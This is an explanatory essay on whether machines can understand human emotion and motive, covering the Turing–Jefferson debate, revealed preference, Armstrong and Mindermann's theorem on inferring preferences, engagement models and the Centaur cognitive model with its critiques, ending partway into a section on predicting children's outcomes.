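# Whether machines can understand human emotions and the human condition, and what behavioural data leave out

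## What it means to understand an emotion

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the first electronic computers of the 1940s about whether a machine could understand human emotion. The question has become practical because companies and public bodies now use software that labels facial expressions, predicts what people will do, or answers them in fluent prose. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which covers several different abilities.

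Suppose a woman whose father died three weeks ago sends a friend this message: "Cleared Dad's kitchen today. Nine jars of the same marmalade. I've brought them all home and I don't even like marmalade. I'm fine." If the friend understands her, that could mean any of five things:

- naming the emotion: this is grief, whatever the last sentence says;
- predicting what she will do: keep the jars for years, perhaps, or fail to turn up at work on Monday;
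- explaining why she feels it: her father bought those jars expecting to eat them, and to throw them out would be to finish off one more thing of his;
- responding fittingly, which here probably means asking about him and leaving the food bank out of it;
- sharing the feeling, so that the message makes the friend sad too.

People often have one of these abilities without the others. A stranger on a train can see that the woman is grieving without knowing why. Her sister may know exactly why the jars came home but be unable to predict whether the woman will be at work on Monday. A printed condolence card is often a fitting response, although a card can't understand grief. A toddler who cries because her mother is crying shares some of the feeling but couldn't explain it.

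So the claim "this machine understands grief" is too vague to test until someone says which ability is meant, and each ability needs a different test. Her employer can check a forecast about Monday by waiting for Monday. An explanation can be checked by asking further questions, such as whether she would have kept the jars if a neighbour had bought them, or if her father had only been moving house. Somebody who has the right explanation can answer those. There is no agreed external test for sharing a feeling.

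Psychologists make a related distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is having a feeling that responds to the other person's emotion and fits it. A con artist who preys on widows needs plenty of cognitive empathy but may have no affective empathy. The feeling has to fit because a man who feels only irritation at a friend's tears is also responding emotionally, but without empathy.

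### Three kinds of system

An emotion recogniser assigns an emotion label to a face, a voice, a body signal such as heart rate, or a piece of text. Its developers usually train it on examples to which human annotators have attached words like "sad" or "angry". What it learns to reproduce is therefore the annotator's word, which may or may not match what the person in the photograph felt. (Psychologists also disagree about what an emotion is, and about how far a face shows one.)

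A behaviour predictor forecasts what a person will do or what will happen to them. Developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, such as whether someone repaid a loan, cancelled a contract or went back into hospital. A phone company's predictor might flag a bereaved woman as likely to close an account because her daily calls to one number have stopped. The forecast could well be right even if nothing in the system represents the death.

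Developers train a language model to continue text, then usually train it further to act as an assistant, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Given the marmalade message, a current model can name the grief, suggest why the jars matter and write a decent reply. Judged by its output alone, it has three of the five abilities. But quite different processes inside the system could produce the same output, and some of them look much more like understanding than others.

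Researchers call an internal state of a system a representation if it carries information about something and the system uses it in producing its output. Unopened post on a doormat carries information about a death in the house, but it isn't a representation, because the doormat doesn't use it to produce any output. In the phone company's predictor, some internal number may rise when the calls stop and push the forecast up, in which case it does represent something. Whether it represents bereavement depends on what else makes it rise. If a quarrel, a new handset or a switch to a messaging app has the same effect, the number represents the absence of calls, and the father's death is only one possible cause of that.

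### Behavioural records and testimony

The three kinds of system also differ in how much they learn from people's own accounts of their lives. A behavioural record consists of stored traces of what people did, such as their choices, clicks, payments, movements and facial expressions. The woman's record might include a payment to a funeral director, the end of those daily calls, and six hours on a Saturday when her phone was at her father's address. Testimony is what people say or write about their own experience, as the woman does in her message.

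The jars show what behavioural data and testimony each leave out. In the behavioural record they appear, if at all, as supermarket purchases on her father's card. The record would be the same whether she took them home out of grief or because she hates waste, so it takes testimony to tell the two apart. But testimony also has faults. People hide what they feel, as she may be doing when she says "I'm fine", or they misjudge it or lack the words for it. Those who write at length about their grief are also hardly a fair sample of those who grieve.

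The boundary between testimony and behaviour is a little blurred, since sending a message is itself an act. A system treats a person's message as testimony if it uses what she wrote about her experience, and as behaviour if it uses only the message's length and the hour she sent it.

Language models are trained on memoirs, letters, novels and forum posts, including many accounts of clearing out a dead parent's house. This undermines, for language models, the common argument that machines cannot understand emotion because they have data only about what people do, and emotion lies behind what people do. The premise about data is roughly true of most behaviour predictors, which learn from little testimony. A critic of language models needs a different argument, for instance that something that has never lost anyone cannot grasp grief from any quantity of words about it. That may be right, but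 it is a claim about the need for felt experience, and the argument about behavioural data does not support it.

### How the dispute began

Crosthwaite's *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* describes the occasion on 9 June 1949 when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson received the Lister Medal at the Royal College of Surgeons. In his lecture, *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused or be warmed by flattery, though it could easily signal such feelings.

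Jefferson gave his reasons in a less famous part of the lecture. *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves's history of the controversy, quotes his view that nobody can explain animals or people by studying nerves alone, because hormones complicate their behaviour and emotion colours their thought. His example was a mechanical tortoise of the kind the researcher Grey Walter had proposed. Such a toy could shrink from bright lights and loud noises and convince a credulous spectator, but Jefferson imagined that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

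When a reporter from *The Times* phoned Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing replied that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, and added that another machine would be the better judge of a sonnet by a machine. The *British Medical Journal* guessed that he was not being entirely serious. But according to Gonçalves, Turing owned a copy of the lecture, marked the sonnet passage heavily in pencil, and gave his considered answer the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

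"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaces the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Against Jefferson, Turing argued that if the only way to be sure a machine has feelings is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure about another person is to be that person. This is solipsism, the position that one can be certain of no mind but one's own, and in practice people politely assume that everyone thinks. Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day when "a winter's day" would scan just as well. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison.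 The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

Turing's imagined oral examination of a machine about its sonnet is a good example, because the answers depend on knowing how a person would feel about being compared to cold weather. Such an examination can test whether a machine names and explains feelings, but not whether felt emotion caused the poem, as Jefferson demanded. Turing expected most of his opponents to drop that demand rather than become solipsists. But they can keep it and still avoid solipsism. A person who believes in her neighbour's feelings partly because the neighbour has a body and a history like hers can still doubt that the machine has feelings. Jefferson's remarks about hormones suggest that he leaned towards this view.

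Turing deliberately built a further limit into the game. Players may boast of their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration, so the game tests only what players say, not what they do when something is at stake. Turing also listed things that people claim a machine will never do, including being kind and falling in love. He attributed such claims to people's experience of crude, single-purpose machines, and thought many were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. He did not respond separately to the claim about kindness. He gave some ground on enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to make a machine enjoy them, but accepted that lacking such pleasures would make it harder for a machine and a person to be friends.

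In the same paper, Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century computer that was never completed, was to be wholly mechanical. Electricity therefore could not be what mattered in comparing computers with brains, and anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed a similar idea into functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. For a functionalist, grief is roughly the state that results from losing a loved person and that causes longing, broken sleep and intrusive memories. Anything with a state that filled this whole role would be grieving, whether it ran on neurons or silicon. A program that only prints "I am grieving" falls far short of this standard. Functionalists can treat understanding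 someone else's grief in the same way, as a matter of what a system can do with its representation of that grief. Those who think a living body is necessary reject the whole approach.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA (1966), a program he wrote. Running a script called DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentence into a question or a stock phrase. In the conversation he published, the user made a remark about getting along with "my mother", and the program replied "Tell me more about your family". In a passage reprinted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), Weizenbaum recalled how quickly and deeply people became involved with the program. His secretary had watched him build it for months, and after a few exchanges with it she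 asked him to leave the room.

This one anecdote is evidence about how readily people confide rather than about the program, which would have failed Turing's oral examination within a few questions. Still, "Tell me more about your family" is a reasonable reply to the woman with the marmalade, and ELIZA could produce it without any of the other four abilities.

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) made this a moral question. Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) described the book's subject as the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do, and quoted Weizenbaum on computer substitutes for functions that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". In a passage that Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes at length, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric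 judgments and may sometimes get them right. He argued that they still ought not to be given these tasks, because they would reach even their correct answers on grounds that no human being should accept.

The passage contains two arguments of different strength. Weizenbaum called those grounds "always and necessarily" unacceptable, which means no technical progress could make them acceptable. But he also wrote that nobody yet had a way of making computers wise, and so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. Anyone who uses Weizenbaum against present-day systems has to decide which argument they are borrowing, because only the second depends on what the systems can now do.

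Two decades later Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, published *Affective Computing* (1997), which gave the field its name and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Picard argued that computers need to recognise and express emotion if they are to deal naturally with people. She suggested that some might also need emotional mechanisms of their own, citing neurological evidence that patients whose brain injuries blunt their emotions also make poor decisions. Jefferson had also seen thought and emotion as entangled, but he took this as a reason to doubt that machines would think. For Picard, recognising emotion meant inferring a person's state from outward signs such as face, voice and pulse, together with reasoning about the person's situation. Many later emotion recognisers used the outward signs without reasoning about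 the situation.

Weizenbaum's moral objection could hold even if Turing and Picard were right about everything machines might do, so there are two questions. The first is what a recogniser, a predictor or a language model can represent of a person's grief, courage or care, given the material it learned from. The second is how much this matters to the woman when such a system scores her loan application, decides on her sick leave or answers her at two in the morning.

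## What behaviour shows about feelings and reasons

A system that learns only from behavioural records can tell two motives apart only if they lead to different behaviour, and often they don't. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an example that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous in *Thick Description*. Two boys each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is signalling conspiratorially to a friend. The movements are identical, so nobody could tell from a film which boy had winked, or whether either had.

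According to Geertz, the movement is a wink because the boy makes it deliberately, to someone in particular, to convey a particular message, by an established social code, and without the rest of the company knowing. None of these features is an extra movement, so a sharper camera would not help to identify the wink, but knowing that the friend got up and left a moment later might.

Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, explained that Ryle and Geertz meant different things by "thick description". For Ryle it was a thin description ("he contracted his eyelid") with adverbs added ("deliberately, as a signal"). Geertz thought that an anthropologist never starts with a thin description, only with conflicting interpretations. Behavioural records fit Ryle's version better, because they contain the thin description but lack the adverbs.

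### Preferences read off choices

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could manage without knowing what goes on in people's minds. In his theory of revealed preference, a shopper who takes *x* when she could have had *y* reveals that she prefers *x*. Older theories derived choices from preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices instead and treats a preference as a formal way of writing them down.

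In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) called this approach "definitional egoism". If utility is just a number that economists assign to whatever a person chooses, an egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class militant all maximise their own utility, so long as their choices are consistent. Economists then explain behaviour by preferences that they have defined by that same behaviour. Sen granted that the theory has some content, because someone who picks *x* over *y* on Monday and *y* over *x* on Tuesday has broken the consistency rule. But even this is hard to test, because she may only like variety, or her tastes may have changed.

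In Sen's view the approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are other sources of information about what people prefer. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them. (He added that economists were not alone in this. An English literature examination at Calcutta University had once asked him to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, and then: "Whom would you choose?")

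*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes a passage in which Sen also distinguished two ways of acting for others. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act, your concern is commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Sympathy and commitment can lead to the same donation to the same charity.

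### Two visitors with the same record

Ruth and Martin don't know each other. Each has an ill father and visits him every Sunday, Ruth mainly from love and Martin mainly from fear of what the family would say. A simple rule can describe them both. Each goes if

*a* × *comfort* + *b* × *notice* > *cost*

where *comfort* is how much good the visit would do the father, from 0 to 1, and *notice* is the chance, also from 0 to 1, that somebody would notice and reproach a missed visit. The cost of the drive and the lost afternoon is usually 4. Ruth's weights are *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, and Martin's are *a* = 1 and *b* = 6.

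On an ordinary Sunday *comfort* and *notice* are both 1, so the left-hand side comes to 7 for both of them and both go. They also both go in snow, when the cost rises to 6, and both stay at home when floods push it to 8. Ten years of such Sundays would show an observer that *a* and *b* add up to something between 6 and 8. They would show nothing about how the total divides between love and fear. For that, *comfort* and *notice* have to change separately:

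| Sunday | *Comfort* | *Notice* | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 7 > 4, goes | 7 > 4, goes |
| Nobody would notice a missed visit | 1 | 0 | 6 > 4, goes | 1 < 4, stays at home |
| The father needs sleep, but an aunt is counting visitors | 0 | 1 | 1 < 4, stays at home | 6 > 4, goes |

On the last of these Sundays, Ruth stays away out of love. Anyone who measured her love by counting visits would mistake her absence for a lack of it.

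Some motives can't be told apart even on the Sunday when nobody would notice. Suppose a third visitor, Helen, feels little for her father but promised her mother she would go. This is commitment in Sen's sense, and like Ruth, she goes whether or not anyone is watching. To tell her from Ruth, an observer would need a different change, such as Helen's mother releasing her from the promise. Aristotle's account of courage includes similar cases, in which shame or fear of punishment keeps a soldier at his post.

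Sundays that help reveal Martin's reasons are also rare, and a log of visits seldom records whether a visit would bring comfort or whether anyone would notice. Collecting the log can also spoil the test. If Martin knows that his phone shares its location with his sister, there are no Sundays when nobody would notice.

### Complete knowledge of behaviour

Suppose someone could watch Ruth in every possible circumstance, floods and aunts included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even this would not reveal what she wants, unless the observer assumes something about how she gets from wanting to doing. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program works backwards from behaviour to the goal behind it. The argument needs three terms:

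- Ruth's policy, π, is the complete list of what she does in every situation.
- Her reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much she wants it.
- Her planner, *p*, is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all her skill, forgetfulness and bias.

So π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π and has to work out both *p* and *R*, which amounts to one equation with two unknowns. At least three solutions fit Ruth perfectly:

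1. She has reward *R*, which is high when her father is comforted, and a rational planner that picks the best action for that goal.
2. She has reward −*R*, so she wants him miserable, and an anti-rational planner that always picks the worst action for her goal.
3. Her reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward it receives. She drives over on Sundays much as a clock strikes the hour.

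The anti-rational solution works because two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann defined the negative of a planner by the rule (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so applying −*p* to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is π again. The planner that produces π from any input makes every possible reward function compatible with everything Ruth does.

More observation can't help, because the observer in the proof already knows the whole policy, π, and can predict Ruth perfectly. The Sunday when nobody would notice distinguished Ruth from Martin only because we assumed their planners would have them both go whenever the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Without that assumption, Martin could have stayed at home because he never cared much, or because he cares a great deal but is very bad at acting on it unless somebody reminds him.

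Scientists normally deal with far-fetched hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. By this measure, the Ruth who wants her father miserable and always fails is about as simple as the Ruth who loves him, because her program needs only two extra minus signs. The Ruth who wants nothing is even simpler, or nearly as simple. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour must together contain enough information to reproduce π, so no program for them can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The version with no wants adds only a few instructions to that program.

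A description of Ruth that her friends would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify her mistakes, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect the prices she is willing to pay. In experiments on this bias, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that such details require information beyond the policy itself, but they offered this part as a conjecture. They also had to assume a "reasonable" programming language, since anybody could invent one in which the favoured answer is a single character. Even if the conjecture were false, her friends' description would only be as simple as the one in which she wants nothing, so we still could not identify it by its simplicity. *R* and −*R* would also still be almost equally simple, and a machine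 that confused them would try to make her father miserable.

The missing piece is what they call a normative assumption, which is a claim about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. One example is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the anti-rational Ruth. Programmers often use a more exact version called noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person. Under this assumption, people make random mistakes but choose the best option most often. But many human mistakes aren't random. A program that assumes noisy rationality will tend to mistake a repeated error for a preference, and so take Martin's forgetfulness for indifference.

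These assumptions are normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. Two friends could agree about everything Martin has done and still disagree about whether he has let himself down. Armstrong and Mindermann connected this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

They also considered looking inside the agent, using a hand of poker as an example. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting as if he does. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she has worked out that she will probably win. If she wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, she has read his confidence as a sign that she will lose. The call fits both of these opposite motives. The steps of her reasoning would show which one she has, because she would calculate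 odds from the cards if she wanted money and study Bob's behaviour if she wanted him. But an investigator would have to know which internal states stand for cards and which for Bob, and those states are not labelled in a brain or a trained network.

### What engagement data leave out

Companies that recommend videos and posts have to make some assumption of this kind, and they usually assume that people choose what they want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argued that algorithms built on this assumption fail to reflect preferences whenever psychological biases affect people's decisions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) had already used a mathematical model to show how this happens.

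Their everyday example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl. A host who refills it may be delighting the guest. Or the guest may be longing for somebody to take the bowl away. In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items. After each one there is a probability *q* that she still wants more, and a probability *p* that impulse carries her on to the next item whether she wants it or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". If the average item is worth *v* to her and the time it takes is worth *W*, then, as long as she visits at all,

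average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0, she looks at 5 items on average and gains 10 units of benefit. Suppose the platform changes its content and her average session doubles to 10 items. The new material may hold her interest for longer (*q* = 0.9), which would double her benefit to 20, or it may be harder to put down (*p* = 5/6), which would halve her benefit to 5.

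If the platform makes the content even more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items and her benefit falls to zero. Past that point she stops visiting. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily, and then a heavy user deletes her account for no visible reason.

This happens in the model even though the platform's only aim is to make its users happy. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. They openly make the normative assumption that a user's considered preferences are her real ones and that her impulses get in the way. Most people who have eaten more than they meant to would probably agree, but session data could not have established this.

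*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, the News Feed algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the auditors controlled for how much the posts interested the user. Yet when they asked users how much they would like to see particular posts, the users valued both groups of friends about equally.

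People may give survey answers that make them look good, so this gap alone proves little. But Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm, which learns from slower, more deliberate choices, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Both findings suggest that the News Feed algorithm had learned from hasty clicks, and that users would have chosen differently with a little thought.

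*The Inversion Problem* compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can turn echo times into distances only because physicists know how fast sound travels through water, and more echoes would be useless without that knowledge. The paper recommends treating clicks the same way. A company can ask a small sample of people what they actually wanted, work out how this relates to what they did, and apply the result to millions of similar users it never asked.

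### The same problem between people

Ruth's friends have never seen her planner or her reward function either, yet they have no doubt that she wants her father comforted. If a machine can't tell this from her behaviour, her friends shouldn't be able to either. Turing drew a similar parallel in his reply to Jefferson. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the parallel, since their theorem also covers human observers. People constantly judge what others want and where others have made mistakes, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

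Research in cognitive science suggests that people understand even strangers by assuming that they act to get as much as they can of what they value. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* describes someone waiting alone in a coffee shop for a friend who hasn't come. The person wonders whether the friend got distracted or mixed up the date, then remembers that the shop has a second branch next to the friend's office and realises that she is probably waiting there. Each of these guesses assumes that the friend wanted to meet and was fairly competent at getting what she wanted.

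One likely source of such assumptions is that people are alike. Martin's neighbour knows how it feels to dread an aunt's disapproval, and reasonably supposes that Martin is much like him. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy, and have often objected that it generalises from a single case. That is a serious fault in a proof that other minds exist, but it matters less in a working assumption, which only has to be right most of the time.

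Conversation also provides information that a record of what Martin does lacks. The neighbour can ask Martin whether he would still go if his aunt moved to Spain. From an honest answer, the neighbour can learn something that ten years of watching his Sundays could not show, because the question concerns a circumstance that has never occurred. But the theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too. What Martin says is part of his policy, and an anti-rational Martin with the opposite wishes would give the same reply. Testimony therefore helps only someone who assumes that people mostly mean what they say and have some idea why they act. Except with remarks like "I'm fine", people do assume this about one another.

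Developers can give a machine several of the same assumptions. Noisy rationality can be written in one line of mathematics, and a rule that trusts survey answers over clicks needs little more. A language model gets much else from its training text, in which people discuss each other's motives and lapses and what somebody would have done if things had been different. When its developers train it to answer as careful human readers would, they add a normative assumption by choosing those readers' judgments as the standard. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which proved that behaviour plus a preference for simplicity is not enough without such assumptions. They called the result "no reason for despair".

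The objection from other minds therefore defeats the claim that the theorem shows people can know each other's wants and machines never can. But a predictor that has only the log of visits still can't work out what the visitor wants. A language model is better placed, but it picks up the assumptions of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, and those assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a family where everyone regards the Sunday visit as a duty, a son may say he goes because people would talk if he didn't, and still love his father as much as Ruth loves hers.

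## Predicting people compared with understanding them

Someone who had watched Ruth and Martin for a few years could predict what they would do on most Sundays without knowing why either of them went. Programs can now make much the same kind of prediction about people in psychology experiments. They are far worse at predicting how people's lives will turn out, partly because the data don't include the events that shaped those lives.

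### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. They gathered 160 experiments in which some 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as plain text. A typical session opens with the instructions for a game, then lists which button the participant pressed in each round and what she won.

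Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta had already trained on ordinary text. Llama's original numbers were kept fixed, and a small set of new adjustable numbers, 0.15% as many, was trained to predict the next human choice in each session. Predictions of the instructions' wording did not count in training. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. For each choice, a model assigns a probability *p* to what the participant actually did, and its penalty is −ln *p*. The penalty is 0 if the model gave that choice a probability of 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it gave each of two buttons a probability of one half. The table shows average penalties, so lower is better. Psychologists wrote each specialised model to explain a single kind of task.

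| Test | Centaur | Llama alone | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama alone gave it 56% and the specialised models 57%. The improvement on any one choice is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The last three rows are harder tests because Centaur's training included no experiment with that story, no gambling game with exactly three options, and no logic problems at all.

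Centaur also did well when Binz and colleagues had it play whole games by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one gambling game it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another study, players had to predict the next move of either a person or an artificial agent. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time but the agent's only 35%, and human players had also been worse at predicting the agent.

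Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition". They describe predicting behaviour across many settings as a step towards a theory of the mind, and leave developing that theory to later work.

### What a specialised model explains

The game with the new story is called the two-step task, and its specialised model offers something that Centaur lacks. In the usual version, a player chooses between two spaceships. The red ship flies to planet A 70% of the time and otherwise to planet B, and the blue ship does the reverse. On the planet, she picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure.

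Suppose a player takes the red ship, lands on planet B against the odds and finds treasure. If she repeats choices that led to treasure, she will take the red ship again. If she uses a mental model of the game, she will switch to the blue ship, because it usually goes to B.

Psychologists can write down both ways of playing. Let every ship and planet start with a value of 0.5, let treasure be worth 1, and let each new experience move a value halfway towards what the player found. The player who repeats what paid off raises the red ship to 0.75 and leaves the blue one at 0.5. The player with a map raises planet B to 0.75 instead, and then works out what each ship is worth:

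red = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

blue = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

People's choices usually show a mixture of the two methods. The specialised model contains both, so researchers can use it to explain why somebody switched ships and to work out what she would do in other circumstances. For instance, if she learned that both ships now flew at random, the map would give her no reason to prefer either. Centaur predicts the choices better, but nobody can find such a reason in its billions of numbers.

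### Where Centaur's accuracy comes from

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's performance depends on information about the task. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the sequence of choices, or replacing the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

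Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions and when it was ordered to output J. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. It did best with the original text, so the instructions made some difference. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what the recorded participants did, and they had never seen that order. A human forecaster who had watched someone press various buttons for twenty rounds would also conclude that the order was having no effect. The test with only the choices is harder to dismiss, because the text left out what the choices were about.

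In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated information about the task from the history of a participant's choices, and found that much of Centaur's advantage came from the history. People repeat choices, alternate between them or favour one side. If a participant presses J nine times in ten, a rule that always gives J a 90% probability will have an average penalty of 0.33. This is better than Centaur's overall average, even though the rule contains nothing about the task. When Xie and Zhu removed the history, Centaur did worse than specialised models on some tasks.

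One of Centaur's original tests supports this. In two experiments, on choosing between gambles and between smaller sums now and larger sums later, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score any model could reach, given how inconsistent people are. Centaur scored above this estimate because it used people's earlier choices, while the estimate treated each choice as independent. When they had it predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models.

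The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the specialised models, because each used the same settings for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person during the session. Learning somebody's habits is legitimate, and people do it too, but a habit such as always taking the left-hand lift reveals little about a person's mind.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could produce. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat much longer ones. The whole list stays in the model's input, so Centaur has nothing like the limited capacity or fading of human working memory, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) points out.

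Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's fit on the two-step task with that of language models not trained for it. They gave these models information about how the game works and a possible pattern of rewards, then compared their answers with 300 human decisions. The fit was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. If this result holds, a good fit on this task does not depend on training with human choices, so it can't be evidence that such training made Centaur's workings more human.

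This comparison is rough, and Da Pelo and colleagues call it descriptive. They could not get probabilities directly from all the models, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted the matches. Because they had set the models to give their most likely answer every time, the counts mostly reflect stray variation in the software and are a poor guide to how uncertain a model was.

They also gave Centaur a score of zero for planning with a map, because its design includes no explicit table of which ship goes where. That seems hasty, because a network can learn to represent such a table during training without anybody designing one. Researchers would have to examine Centaur's internal workings to find out whether it did.

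*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur is becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Centaur's poor predictions of the artificial agent show that it has become tuned to people, but they don't answer this objection, because training on records of the agent might well have tuned it to the agent.

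Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its article on the dispute. Their best defence is probably their paper's tests on new people and new tasks. But success with new participants doesn't rule out a shortcut, because they also repeat themselves and alternate. The logic problems are better evidence, though even there Centaur gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama alone. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with intact text.

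Burr's verdict is reasonable. The critics have shown that Centaur can score well without information a person would need to understand the task, but not what it does when it has that information. The experiments also mostly test learning and decision-making, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about whether it understands grief or fear.

### Using predictions to find explanations

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for an explanation. In one experiment, participants saw two products, each rated good or bad by four experts who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, how people were choosing. It suggested that participants picked the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

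This rule fitted better than the explanations in the original study but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better). The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People were weighing expertise against the number of good ratings, not just using the best expert to break ties. A new rule that took a weighted average of the two scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and is easy for anybody to understand.

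Centaur's predictions showed that the first rule had missed something predictable, but the explanation came from examining the cases where the rule failed. A group of sociologists used a similar approach to study people's lives.

### A contest to predict school grades

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American children born in large cities around 2000. Researchers surveyed the families at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, questioning parents, teachers and eventually the children. In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15. One was the child's average grade in four school subjects, on a scale from 1 to 4.

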